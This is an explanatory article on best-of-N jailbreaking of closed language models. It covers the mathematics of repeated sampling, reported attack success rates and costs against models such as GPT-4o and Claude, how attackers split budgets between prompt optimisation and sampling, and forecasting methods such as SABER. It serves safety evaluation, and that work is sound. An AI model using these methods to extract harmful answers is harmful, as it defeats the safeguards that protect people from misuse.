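# Repeated sampling and search against closed AI models: how they work and how providers can limit them

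## Closed models, sampling and what a refusal shows

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, draws each answer at random from a range of possible answers, some much more likely than others. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and someone who makes such a request once will usually get a refusal. Repeated sampling means making the request many times, in the same or different words, to try to get one of the rare answers in which the model helps.

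The practice matters most for closed models. A model's weights are the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine its behaviour. The developer of an open model publishes the weights, so anyone can run the model on their own computer or alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers, and outsiders can reach the model only through an app or an API, the interface through which other programs send requests. Outsiders then have black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but can't see what happens in between. The provider decides how many samples each customer can draw.

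### How a model draws an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in the request and everything it has written so far, and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. For a request x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T:

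P(answer | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) treats this process as a tree. Every partial answer is a node, every possible next token is a branch, and a finished answer is one path through the tree. The early branches matter a great deal because an answer that opens with an apology tends to become a refusal, while one that opens by agreeing tends to provide help.

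Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. The model gives every token a raw score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities. This raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. Suppose that at temperature 1 the first token of a refusal is 999 times as likely as the first token of a helpful answer. At temperature 0.5 the ratio is 999 squared, or about a million to one. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, so in theory the helpful opening never appears.

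Some variation remains even at temperature 0. Anthropic's *Method* page for the setting gives a default of 1, and Anthropic warns there that results at 0 "will not be fully deterministic". Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes the same behaviour in language-model APIs generally. According to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes from the article, the main cause is that servers process requests in batches whose size changes with the load. These changes alter the rounding in the arithmetic, which occasionally makes a different token the most likely one.

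*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much refusals vary with random seed and temperature. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, running each request 20 times per model, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model classified the answers as refusals, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one kind of answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 5.1% among runs at temperature 0 and 23.6% among runs at temperature 1.

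More variation did not lead to more compliance, however, which was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because the answers were less coherent. Instability also differed by subject. Larsen classed 89% of the requests for copyrighted text as unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Much of the instability therefore seems to occur where the models had no clear rule to follow.

### Safety training, jailbreaks and judges

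Developers give a model safety training after it has learned from a huge body of text. They show it examples of good answers and reward the answers that people prefer, which makes it likely to refuse harmful requests. This training mostly changes how probable a harmful answer is, so the knowledge needed to write one can stay in the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, notes that attackers may later try to recover the harmful capabilities that safety training was meant to curb.

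A jailbreak is an attempt by the model's own user to get round those restrictions. People often confuse it with prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail. Willison (2024) discusses this confusion, and terminology still varies. Vassilev and colleagues call the third-party attack "indirect" prompt injection and use "direct prompt injection" for some attacks by users. The two cases differ in who wants the output. A jailbreaker wants the harmful answer, sees every reply and can ask again at once. In a prompt injection the user is often the victim, for example when hidden text on a page makes an assistant recommend a fraudulent product, and the person who planted the text may never see the reply. Repeated sampling involves constantly checking replies and retrying, so it suits a jailbreaker much better.

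Measuring jailbreaks takes a set of harmful requests and a judge (the person, model or program that decides whether an answer counts as harmful). *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) supplies both. Its 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text alone and 110 that include an image, range from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment and copyright. The researchers drew on AI companies' usage policies and removed requests that many people might make for innocent reasons. The judge is a language model they trained for the task, except on copyright requests, where a program checks whether the protected text appears in the answer.

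HarmBench's attack success rate is the share of test prompts that elicit the harmful behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues assume greedy decoding, with one answer per prompt, which saves computing time but doesn't capture how answers vary between random samples. A measure for repeated sampling must also account for the number of attempts. ASR@N, the attack success rate at N, is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

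Judge models also make mistakes. Larsen had two of them label the same roughly 35,000 answers, and they agreed on 89.1%. In 940 cases, one labeled the answer a refusal and the other labeled it full compliance. One of the judges sometimes gave different labels to answers with identical text.

### One refusal is one draw

A refusal shows which response the model gave on one occasion. It provides very little information about the probability of other responses, which can differ enormously between two models that both refuse.

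Kapoor and colleagues tested this on four open models with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a set similar to HarmBench. Under greedy decoding, all four models refused every request, so an ordinary evaluation would have scored them as equally safe. The researchers then followed at most the two most likely tokens at each step for the first eight tokens. Another model labelled the resulting openings as harmful or safe, and the researchers added up the probabilities of the harmful ones. This total probability was 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.211 for Mistral 7B. Taken at face value, Mistral would begin a harmful answer about one time in five, and Llama about one time in 500.

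These figures are rough because the method covers only the first eight tokens of an answer and ignores every unlikely branch. To compare them with real behaviour, the researchers put 30 of the requests into 18 jailbreak templates, sampled 100 answers to each of the 540 resulting prompts, and used a different judge. Prompts with more hidden harmful probability still tended to produce more harmful answers, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73. However, the calculation needs the model's token probabilities, which outsiders can't freely read from a closed model, so they mostly have to estimate from samples.

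The per-attempt probability, p, is the chance that a single attempt at a given request yields a harmful answer. A single refusal is weak evidence that p is low, since it would occur half the time even if p were one half. A hundred refusals in a row are better evidence, since a p of 3% or more would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. But if p is one in a thousand, a hundred straight refusals would still occur about 90% of the time. Vassilev and colleagues similarly warn that safety testing in general may miss weaknesses open to "actors with more time, resourcing, or luck".

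### The chance of at least one success

The arithmetic is short. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Multiplying out the bracket gives pN − ½N(N − 1)p² + …, and when pN is well below 1 the first term dominates. The chance of success is then close to pN, and doubling the attempts nearly doubles it. Note that pN has to be small here, and a small p alone isn't enough. For p = 0.001 the numbers are:

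| Attempts (N) | pN | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

A model that refuses 99.9% of the time is therefore almost certain to give at least one harmful answer to someone with 10,000 independent tries. In the last row, pN no longer approximates a probability, but it is still the expected number of harmful answers.

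Let E be the average number of attempts needed for the first success. The attacker always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and they are back at the start, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. With p = 0.001, the average is 1,000 attempts. The number varies widely between searches. Half would succeed within 693 attempts, and one in twenty would need about 3,000 or more.

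Larsen reports a far shorter wait, a median of 2 attempts, for the 454 pairs of request and model in which the model complied at least once. With 20 answers per request, the lowest rate above zero is one in 20, so the data can't show a wait longer than 20 attempts. A request with p = 0.001 would show no compliance 98% of the time and would drop out of the count. The result shows that models comply with borderline requests after few attempts, but it doesn't measure the rare failures that would take thousands of attempts to find.

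The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which holds best when each one starts a fresh conversation with the same model at the same settings. The assumption still holds if the attacker varies the wording at random, provided each variation is chosen independently, and p is then the average over the possible wordings. It fails near temperature 0, where repeats of a request mostly return the same answer, and when the provider reacts to earlier attempts. The formula applies to only one request at a time, because p differs between requests.

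*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) compared single and repeated attempts at 159 HarmBench requests. Asked once in plain words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, each with small random changes to the text, the shares rose to 78% and 50%. Part of the rise came from the text changes rather than repetition, and both models are long out of date. Still, the Gemini result shows that testing each request once can miss harmful answers that repeated, varied attempts would find.

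### What the attacker needs

This kind of search requires only text access to the model, a budget and a way to recognise success. Hughes and colleagues used neither the model's weights nor its log-probabilities, which some APIs return for each token.

The number of attempts, N, is limited by money and accounts. Attempts are cheap. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of running their method with N = 100 on GPT-4o at $9. Refused requests can cost even less. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, does not bill customers of Claude Fable 5 for requests that it blocks before the model starts writing, though it does bill for any output the model produced before a later block. Accounts may therefore be the tighter limit, since a provider that notices the attempts can close the accounts used to make them.

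Successes are hard to identify among 10,000 answers because reading them all is slow and an automatic judge makes mistakes. If p = 0.001 and the judge catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will flag about 10 real successes and 100 false ones. Roughly ten in eleven flagged answers are then false alarms, and this share grows as successes become rarer. Hughes and colleagues checked by hand every answer that their judge had flagged, and they attribute an apparent levelling-off in some of their success curves to false alarms that ended the search too soon.

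A truly compliant answer may also be wrong. Mazeika and colleagues count malicious code as a success even when it doesn't work, because they want to measure the model's willingness separately from its skill. That is sensible for testing refusals, but it means that a success rate overstates what an attacker gains. If p = 0.001 and one compliant answer in four is correct, an attacker needs an average of 1,000 attempts to get a compliant answer and 4,000 to get a correct one. By then the attacker has about four compliant answers and has to find out which one to trust.

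For some aims, checking an answer is easy. Anyone can recognize an abusive message, and a programmer can run a piece of code. Checking instructions for a long technical process is harder because it takes expertise, materials and time, and acting on a wrong version can be expensive or dangerous. An attacker who can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones gains little from further sampling, which only adds answers that look equally plausible.

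## Repeating a request until one answer gets through

Because a closed model's answers vary randomly, an attacker who can recognise a harmful answer can send the same request repeatedly. They judge each answer, discard it if it is a refusal, and try again until one passes. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. John von Neumann described the general method in 1951 as a way to sample from a difficult distribution by drawing from an easier one and discarding some of the results. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes the version for language models, in which software keeps drawing outputs and discards those that violate a constraint. For a jailbreaker, the constraint is that the answer must be judged harmful.

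### What comes out of the filter

Take one particular harmful answer, y. The search returns y if every earlier attempt failed and the current attempt happens to produce y. Adding up over all the attempts on which this could happen gives

P(search returns y) = P(y) × [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] = P(y) / p

The bracket is a geometric series that sums to 1/p. The search therefore multiplies the probability of every harmful answer by the same factor, 1/p, and reduces the probability of every other answer to zero. The result is the model's own distribution, conditioned on the answer being harmful. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves the same result for any constraint that an output either meets or breaks.

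Suppose a model refuses 99.9% of the time and otherwise gives one of three harmful answers, with probabilities of 0.06%, 0.03% and 0.01%. Filtering out the refusals raises these to 60%, 30% and 10%, but the answers themselves are no better. If only the rarest of the three would work in practice, nine searches in ten end with a useless answer.

This assumes a perfect judge. With a real one, the survivors are whatever the judge accepts, including its false alarms.

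### How far the search moves the model

A common measure of how much one distribution differs from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the model's original distribution P and the filtered distribution Q it is

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) log(Q(y) / P(y))

The ratio inside the logarithm is the factor by which the search has raised an answer's probability, and the formula averages its logarithm over the answers that the search returns. Rejection sampling raises every surviving answer by the same factor, 1/p, so the average is simply

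D(Q‖P) = log(1/p)

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. A p of one in a thousand gives 6.9 nats, and a p of one in a million gives 13.8. The average number of attempts is 1/p, which equals e^D, so it grows exponentially with the divergence, as *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) points out. Doubling the divergence squares the average number of attempts. If a developer's training cuts p to a tenth, the divergence rises by only 2.3 nats, but the attacker needs ten times as many attempts on average.

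*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* shows that, of all the distributions that always meet a constraint, rejection sampling produces the one closest to the model's original distribution. So log(1/p) is the smallest divergence from the original that can guarantee a harmful answer.

### Stopping after N attempts

Best-of-N draws a preset number of answers, N, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score, which may still be a refusal. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats "rejection sampling" as another name for best-of-N, and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that many papers do the same, although the two methods can differ. Developers mostly use best-of-N for legitimate purposes, such as picking the most helpful of 64 draft answers.

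The standard formula for how far best-of-N moves the model is

D ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

Keeping the best of N answers is roughly like sampling from the top 1/N of the model's range, which would give log N. But best-of-N is less selective, since the best of 100 answers falls outside the top 1% about 37% of the time. The formula corrects for this by subtracting (N − 1)/N, which rises from 0 towards 1 as N grows. It gives 3.6 nats for 100 attempts and 8.2 for 10,000. By OpenAI's estimate, reaching 10 nats takes an N of about 60,000, whereas OpenAI's training by reinforcement learning typically got that far before the results began to deteriorate. Repetition is therefore a practical way to make small changes to a model's behaviour, but large changes take a great many attempts.

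*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In one simple example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Once N reaches about ten, best-of-N almost always returns the good one, and more attempts change almost nothing. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing without limit.

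A judge that only answers "harmful" or "not harmful" puts a jailbreaker in much the same position. For p = 0.001, the bound and the true divergence, in nats, are:

| Attempts (N) | Bound | True divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 6.9 |

At 100 attempts the search usually fails and returns a refusal, so the divergence is still small. By 10,000 attempts it almost always succeeds, and the divergence levels off at log(1/p). Going on to 100,000 gains the attacker nothing more, because a yes-or-no judge can't rank one harmful answer above another. A judge that gave grades could, and more attempts would then keep shifting the results towards the answers it graded highest. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is close to the true value when no two answers have the same score and each answer is so unlikely that the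 N draws rarely repeat one.

Under the bound, a customer with 100 attempts at a fixed prompt can't shift the distribution of the model's answers by more than 3.6 nats. The bound doesn't cover changes to the prompt, because a new prompt produces a new starting distribution.

### Best-of-N Jailbreaking

Most later work on repeated attempts cites a study that Hughes and colleagues released in December 2024. A 2023 paper, which they credit, had already resampled models under varied decoding settings to find harmful outputs. But they ran the search on leading closed models, with far more samples than usual.

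For each of the 159 HarmBench requests, a program made small random changes that left the text readable to a person, sent the result to the model at temperature 1 and had GPT-4o judge the answer. It repeated this with new changes until GPT-4o flagged an answer as harmful or the program reached 10,000 attempts. An answer counted as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete, but the program ignored very short answers and those that only restated the request. The method is closer to rejection sampling than its name suggests, because it stops at the first success instead of looking for the best one.

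The costs below include the judge:

| Model | ASR@100 | Cost | ASR@10,000 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | $13 | 92% | $1,311 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | $9 | 89% | $866 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | $14 | 78% | $1,352 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | $34 | 50% | $3,428 |

The success rate against Sonnet was 41% after a hundred attempts, compared with 0.6% for a single plain request. Returns diminish beyond a hundred attempts. On GPT-4o, spending $9 gave a success rate of 49%, and spending another $857 raised it by 40 percentage points. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to this slowing growth.

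The same approach worked with random changes to images and recorded speech, although changing images worked less well than changing text. With 7,200 attempts per request on GPT-4o, it succeeded on 56% of image requests and 87% of text requests. In the version of their paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Hughes and colleagues also reported that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 were similarly vulnerable.

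The researchers switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. The table shows how models from 2024 responded to repeated requests, and it is a poor guide to what the same spending would achieve against a current product.

### Chance in the answer and chance in the prompt

In each attempt in this experiment, the program randomly draws a version of the request, and then the model randomly draws an answer to that version. If version v gives a harmful answer with probability p_v, then p is the average of p_v over all versions. If someone repeats the original wording instead, every attempt has that wording's probability, however low it is.

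Suppose the original wording of a request succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. Of the altered versions, 99 in 100 never succeed and one in 100 succeeds 30% of the time, so an altered version succeeds 0.3% of the time on average. Over 500 attempts, an attacker who repeats the original has a 5% chance of at least one success, while an attacker who tries a new altered version each time has a 78% chance. Most altered versions do worse than the original, but each bad one uses up only one attempt, and the attacker needs only one success.

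Hughes and colleagues separated the effect of repetition from the effect of altering the prompt by also sending each unaltered request 500 times at temperature 1. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 altered attempts produced a harmful answer to 24% of requests. That is 3.5 times the rate for plain repetition, which therefore succeeded on about 7% of requests, compared with zero for a single attempt.

The paper's figures for the other two models conflict. Its text gives altered requests success rates of 56% on GPT-4o and 68% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 22 and 3.5 times the rates for plain repetition. Its cost table lists 66% for GPT-4o and 57% for Sonnet at the same number of attempts. The text probably swaps the two models' names, in which case plain repetition reached about 19% on GPT-4o and 2.5% on Sonnet. Either way, varying the prompt multiplied the success rate by at least 3.5.

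Hughes and colleagues found no pattern in the successful alterations. They attribute the gain to variety itself, which spreads the model's answers over a wider range. The altered requests still worked at temperature 0, where nearly all the randomness comes from the prompt.

### Do successful prompts work twice?

If an altered prompt has succeeded once, how often will it succeed again? A search is more likely to stop on versions with a high p_v, so the expected repeat rate is higher than the average over all versions:

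expected repeat rate = (average of p_v²) / (average of p_v)

In the invented example this is 30%, a hundred times the average per-attempt probability. The formula also gives two extremes to compare with real data. If every version had the same p, a successful prompt would be no more likely than any other to work the next time. If each version either always or never worked, a successful prompt would work every time.

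The measured rates lie between these extremes. Hughes and colleagues sent each successful prompt another 100 times and counted the harmful answers:

| Model | Repeat rate, temperature 1 | Repeat rate, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

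The paper's summary figures are inconsistent. The six rates average about 29% at temperature 1 and 33% at temperature 0, but the caption gives averages of 32% and 47%, the text gives 30% for temperature 1, and the introduction gives about 20%. The rates for the separate models are a better guide than any of the summary figures. At temperature 0, many prompts worked either almost always or almost never.

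Hughes and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that the method exploits randomness and doesn't discover reliable jailbreaks. The search benefited from randomness in the model's answers, but it also found prompts that worked much more often than the ones it started with. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about half of the requests took more than 250 attempts, so a typical altered version of those requests must have worked well under 1% of the time. The prompts that succeeded worked 46% of the time on average when they were sent again.

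A developer who tries to confirm a reported jailbreak by sending the prompt once may see only a refusal. If every prompt worked at its model's average repeat rate, a single attempt would be refused 54% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 85% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro. At the Gemini rate, the developer would need 19 straight refusals to say with 95% confidence that the prompt now works less than 15% of the time. A prompt that works 15% of the time is still useful to an attacker, because it gives another harmful answer about every seven attempts.

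### Improving the prompt or sampling more

Random changes are the cheapest way to find a better prompt, but an attacker can also search more deliberately. Hughes and colleagues found that adding an existing jailbreak to every request cut the attempts needed for a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 218. An attacker with a limited budget therefore has to decide how to split it between improving the prompt and sampling answers.

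Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, treat this as a problem of dividing a fixed amount of computing. In a simplified form, the attacker chooses a number of improvement steps T and a number of samples N to maximise

1 − (1 − p_T)^N, subject to T × (cost of a step) + N × (cost of a sample) ≤ budget

Here p_T is the per-attempt probability of success after T steps. While success is unlikely, the chance that at least one of N samples succeeds is close to p_T × N, so another step helps only if it raises p by a larger factor than it lowers N. Suppose a step uses as much of the budget as 92 samples. The step then has to raise p by about 10% if the remaining budget covers 1,000 samples, and by 85% if it covers only 200.

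The figure of 92 is the actual one for GCG, a well-known method that uses a model's weights to work out which changes to a prompt will help. Across the five methods that Beyer and colleagues tested, one step took as much compute as drawing 35 to 392 samples. Yet nearly all earlier attacks used their whole budget on steps and drew a single answer at the end.

The researchers ran the five methods on 100 HarmBench requests against four open models, two of them with special defences, and saved every intermediate prompt. They then sampled many answers from each prompt so that they could later compare different ways of dividing computing between steps and samples. Shifting computing from steps to samples raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points for the same total computing, or matched the original success rate with up to a hundred times less. Taking all the samples at the end worked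 about as well as spreading them over the run.

Drawing more samples also changed which of two models looked safer. After 250 steps of GCG, with one answer per prompt, the attack succeeded on 20% of requests to Gemma 3 1B and 37% of those to Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 answers per prompt, it succeeded on 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama. Against a Llama 2 model trained to go back to refusing even after it has begun to comply, the success rate rose from 4% to 52%, so a test with one answer per prompt would have missed almost all of that model's weakness.

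Beyer and colleagues compared the prompts from each step of the search with those from the first step and found that only GCG, and to a lesser extent one other method, consistently improved them. The other methods may owe much of their reported success to trying the model again at every step. GCG worked mainly by making refusals rarer, which raised p in the terms used above. When the model did comply, its answers were about as harmful late in the attack as early on.

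*Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off on a set of mostly older models. GCG took about 15 minutes to produce one prompt and succeeded on 86% of requests. A small language model with no special training wrote a hundred variations in about eight seconds, and for 79% of requests at least one variation worked.

Beetham and colleagues also prove that best-of-N approaches the best possible attacker, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/(N − 1). This shortfall is in the score that their attack maximises, not in its success rate. If only one prompt in a billion worked, their bound on the shortfall for 1,000 samples would be about 0.02, but only about one in a million searches of that size would find a working prompt.

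Two things limit how far these results apply to closed models. Beyer and colleagues tested only open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and GCG can't run without the weights. They also measured effort by computing used, while the customer of a closed model may run out of attempts first. Some methods use a second model on the attacker's own machine to rewrite the prompt after each refusal. Each rewrite takes a lot of computing but may use only one attempt, so refining the prompt becomes more attractive again when attempts are scarce.

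### How many attempts a test should make

In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) studied how many answers a tester should draw per request. They took requests from JailbreakBench, drew one to five answers to each from several small open models, and counted a request as a failure if any answer was harmful. The failure rate rose with every increase in the number of answers, but most of the rise came early. They recommend about three answers as a practical compromise.

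The evidence for that number is thin. The models are tiny by current standards (the largest Qwen model has 1.5 billion parameters), and the researchers used simple rules to judge the answers. With three answers per request, they had just 16 successes on one model and four on another. More importantly, a test that stops at five answers can't show what the next thousand would contain. The early rise comes from requests with a high p, which succeed within a few attempts. The curve then flattens because the remaining requests have a p too low to show up in a handful of attempts. The success rates that Hughes and colleagues measured kept rising long after the first hundred attempts.

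Larsen also recommends at least three samples, but for finding out how a model usually responds. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the model's most common response over 20 samples for 92.5% of requests. Three answers raised the match to 95.1%, and ten raised it to 97.8%. A few answers are therefore enough for that purpose, but a tester needs far more to learn whether an attacker with thousands of attempts will succeed.

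## How success grows with the number of attempts

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N applies to a single request. A published success rate is an average over a test set, and it grows differently with N because p varies between requests. Suppose half the requests in a set succeed on 20% of attempts and the other half on 0.01%. The average p is about 10%, and if every request had that p, more than 99.99% of them would succeed at least once in 100 attempts. With the actual mix, nearly all of the first half and 1% of the second half succeed at least once, so ASR@100 is about 50%.

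In general,

ASR@N = 1 − average of (1 − p)^N over all requests

If a request has probability p of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. A request with p = 3/N therefore has a 5% chance of failing every time, one with p = 1/N has a 37% chance, and one with p = 0.1/N has a 90% chance. The requests that still fail after N attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/N, so the success rate depends on how many requests fall below that threshold, which is one in ten for 10 attempts and one in 10,000 for 10,000 attempts. To forecast success at large N, a tester has to estimate how many requests have a very small p, using tests too short for most of those requests to succeed.

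Hughes and colleagues found that the same requests tend to be hard for different models. For each model, they ranked their 159 requests by how many attempts each one took. The rankings for most pairs of models had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. The exception was a Llama 3 model with a defence called circuit breaking, whose rankings had correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5 with the others. That defence seems to protect against a different set of requests.

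### A straight line on a log plot

Hughes and colleagues described the growth of success with a power law:

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line with slope −b. The slope was similar for many models, but the value of a varied a good deal. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the measured success rate was 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000. A line through these two points has b = 0.28 and a = 3.2, which implies a success rate of about 62% at 1,000 attempts. If the line continued, the rate would reach 95% after about 3 million attempts per request.

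To test the formula, the researchers fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the rest. For text, the forecasts of ASR@10,000 were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. Forecasts to 7,200 attempts were off by 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for speech. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models on which the attack eventually succeeded most. On GPT-4o, success also grew slightly faster than the formula predicted.

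The power law describes the data but doesn't explain why success grows this way or when the pattern might stop. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits a different curve, a saturating exponential, to success as a function of the attacker's computing resources, so a smooth fit over a limited range is weak evidence for any particular formula.

### Giving p a distribution

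Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, start from the variation between requests. They assume that the values of p follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its density is proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

and its mean is α/(α + β). A small α puts many requests close to p = 0. Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives an exact result for the share of requests that resist all N attempts:

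1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large N, the second bracket approaches N^(−α), so

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

This explains the straight line that Hughes and colleagues saw. When ASR@N is close to 1, −log(ASR@N) nearly equals 1 − ASR@N, and their b equals α.

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. With these values, the average p is 9.1%, but half of the requests have a p below about 4%, and roughly one in eight has a p below 0.1%. The middle column below shows the results of the exact formula, and the last column shows what would happen if every request had the average p.

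| Attempts (N) | ASR@N with varying p | ASR@N with p = 9.1% throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | about 100% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | about 100% |

The large-N approximation is already good at 100 attempts, where it gives 73.2%. It is useless for a single attempt because it gives a negative success rate.

With α = 0.4, halving the share of requests that still fail takes 2^(1/α), or about 5.7, times as many attempts. A smaller α makes progress slower. The paper's discussion at one point wrongly links a small α to rapid growth in risk, which contradicts its own formula for the attempts needed, where 1/α is an exponent.

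To forecast, Feng and colleagues make n attempts at each request, count the successes and find the α and β that make those counts most likely. They then scale up from the measured success rate at n:

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

The method, called SABER, uses the successes on some requests to estimate how many of the requests with no successes have a small but nonzero p. Estimating each p separately, as successes divided by attempts, fails for the hard requests. A request with no successes in 100 attempts would get an estimate of zero, which implies that it will never succeed, however many attempts are made.

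They tested this on the same 159 HarmBench requests, with three attacks, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and the closed model GPT-4.1-mini) and two automatic judges. They drew 10,000 samples per request to measure ASR@1,000, then forecast it from 100 samples. The forecasts were off by 1.66 points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. The paper's introduction gives this error as 1.25, but its abstract gives 1.66, which is also the average of the twelve errors in its results table. The largest error was 6 points, and the forecasts tended to be too low.

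The method can also estimate how many attempts are needed to reach a given success rate. Using 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues forecast that random text changes would need 466 attempts to reach a 95% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B. The true number was 484. In two other cases, the forecasts were off by 12% and 19%.

The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the twelve settings. It fit worst where an unusually large share of requests either almost always or almost never succeeded. Under a Beta distribution, every request eventually succeeds, but a real model might never answer some of them. Feng and colleagues therefore describe an extension in which a fraction π of requests has p = 0, so ASR@N levels off at 1 − π. Researchers can rarely tell from data whether such requests exist, because a request with p of one in a million has a 99% chance of failing all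 of 10,000 attempts.

### Why rankings reverse

Two attacks can differ in α as well as in average success rate, so the one that does better on the first attempt may fall behind after more attempts. Feng and colleagues found this when they tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One, ADV-LLM, adds text to the request, written by a language model trained for this purpose. The other randomly changes letters in the request, as Hughes and colleagues did. ADV-LLM did better on the first attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

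| | ADV-LLM | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted α | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Fitted β | 0.44 | 2.14 |
| ASR@1 implied by the fit | 27% | 15% |
| ASR@15 implied by the fit | 52% | 56% |
| Measured ASR@1,000 | 75% | 93% |

The fitted distribution of success rates for ADV-LLM peaks at both ends, meaning the attack works almost every time on some requests and almost never on others. Repeating it therefore adds little. Random changes rarely work on the first attempt for any request, but there are fewer requests on which they almost never work. Halving the share of requests that still fail takes about 76 times as many attempts with ADV-LLM and 6.5 times as many with random changes. A developer who tested each attack only once would put the most effort into stopping ADV-LLM, although it matters less against a persistent attacker.

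### A floor under p

The power law relies on a supply of ever harder requests. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, consider what happens if that supply runs out because even the safest request keeps some minimum p. Their formula adds an exponential term:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

The exponent ν corresponds to α, and C is a constant. The new parameter is μ = −log(1 − p_min), where p_min is the lowest p that any request can have. If p_min is zero, μ is also zero and the formula reduces to the power law.

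A floor has little effect on ASR until N approaches 1/p_min, and then it largely determines ASR. If each attempt at every request in the example above had an additional, independent 0.1% chance of success, ASR@100 would rise only from 73.6% to 76.1%, but ASR@1,000 would rise from 89.4% to 96.1%. After 10,000 attempts, only about two requests in a million would have no successful attempt, compared with one in 24 without the floor.

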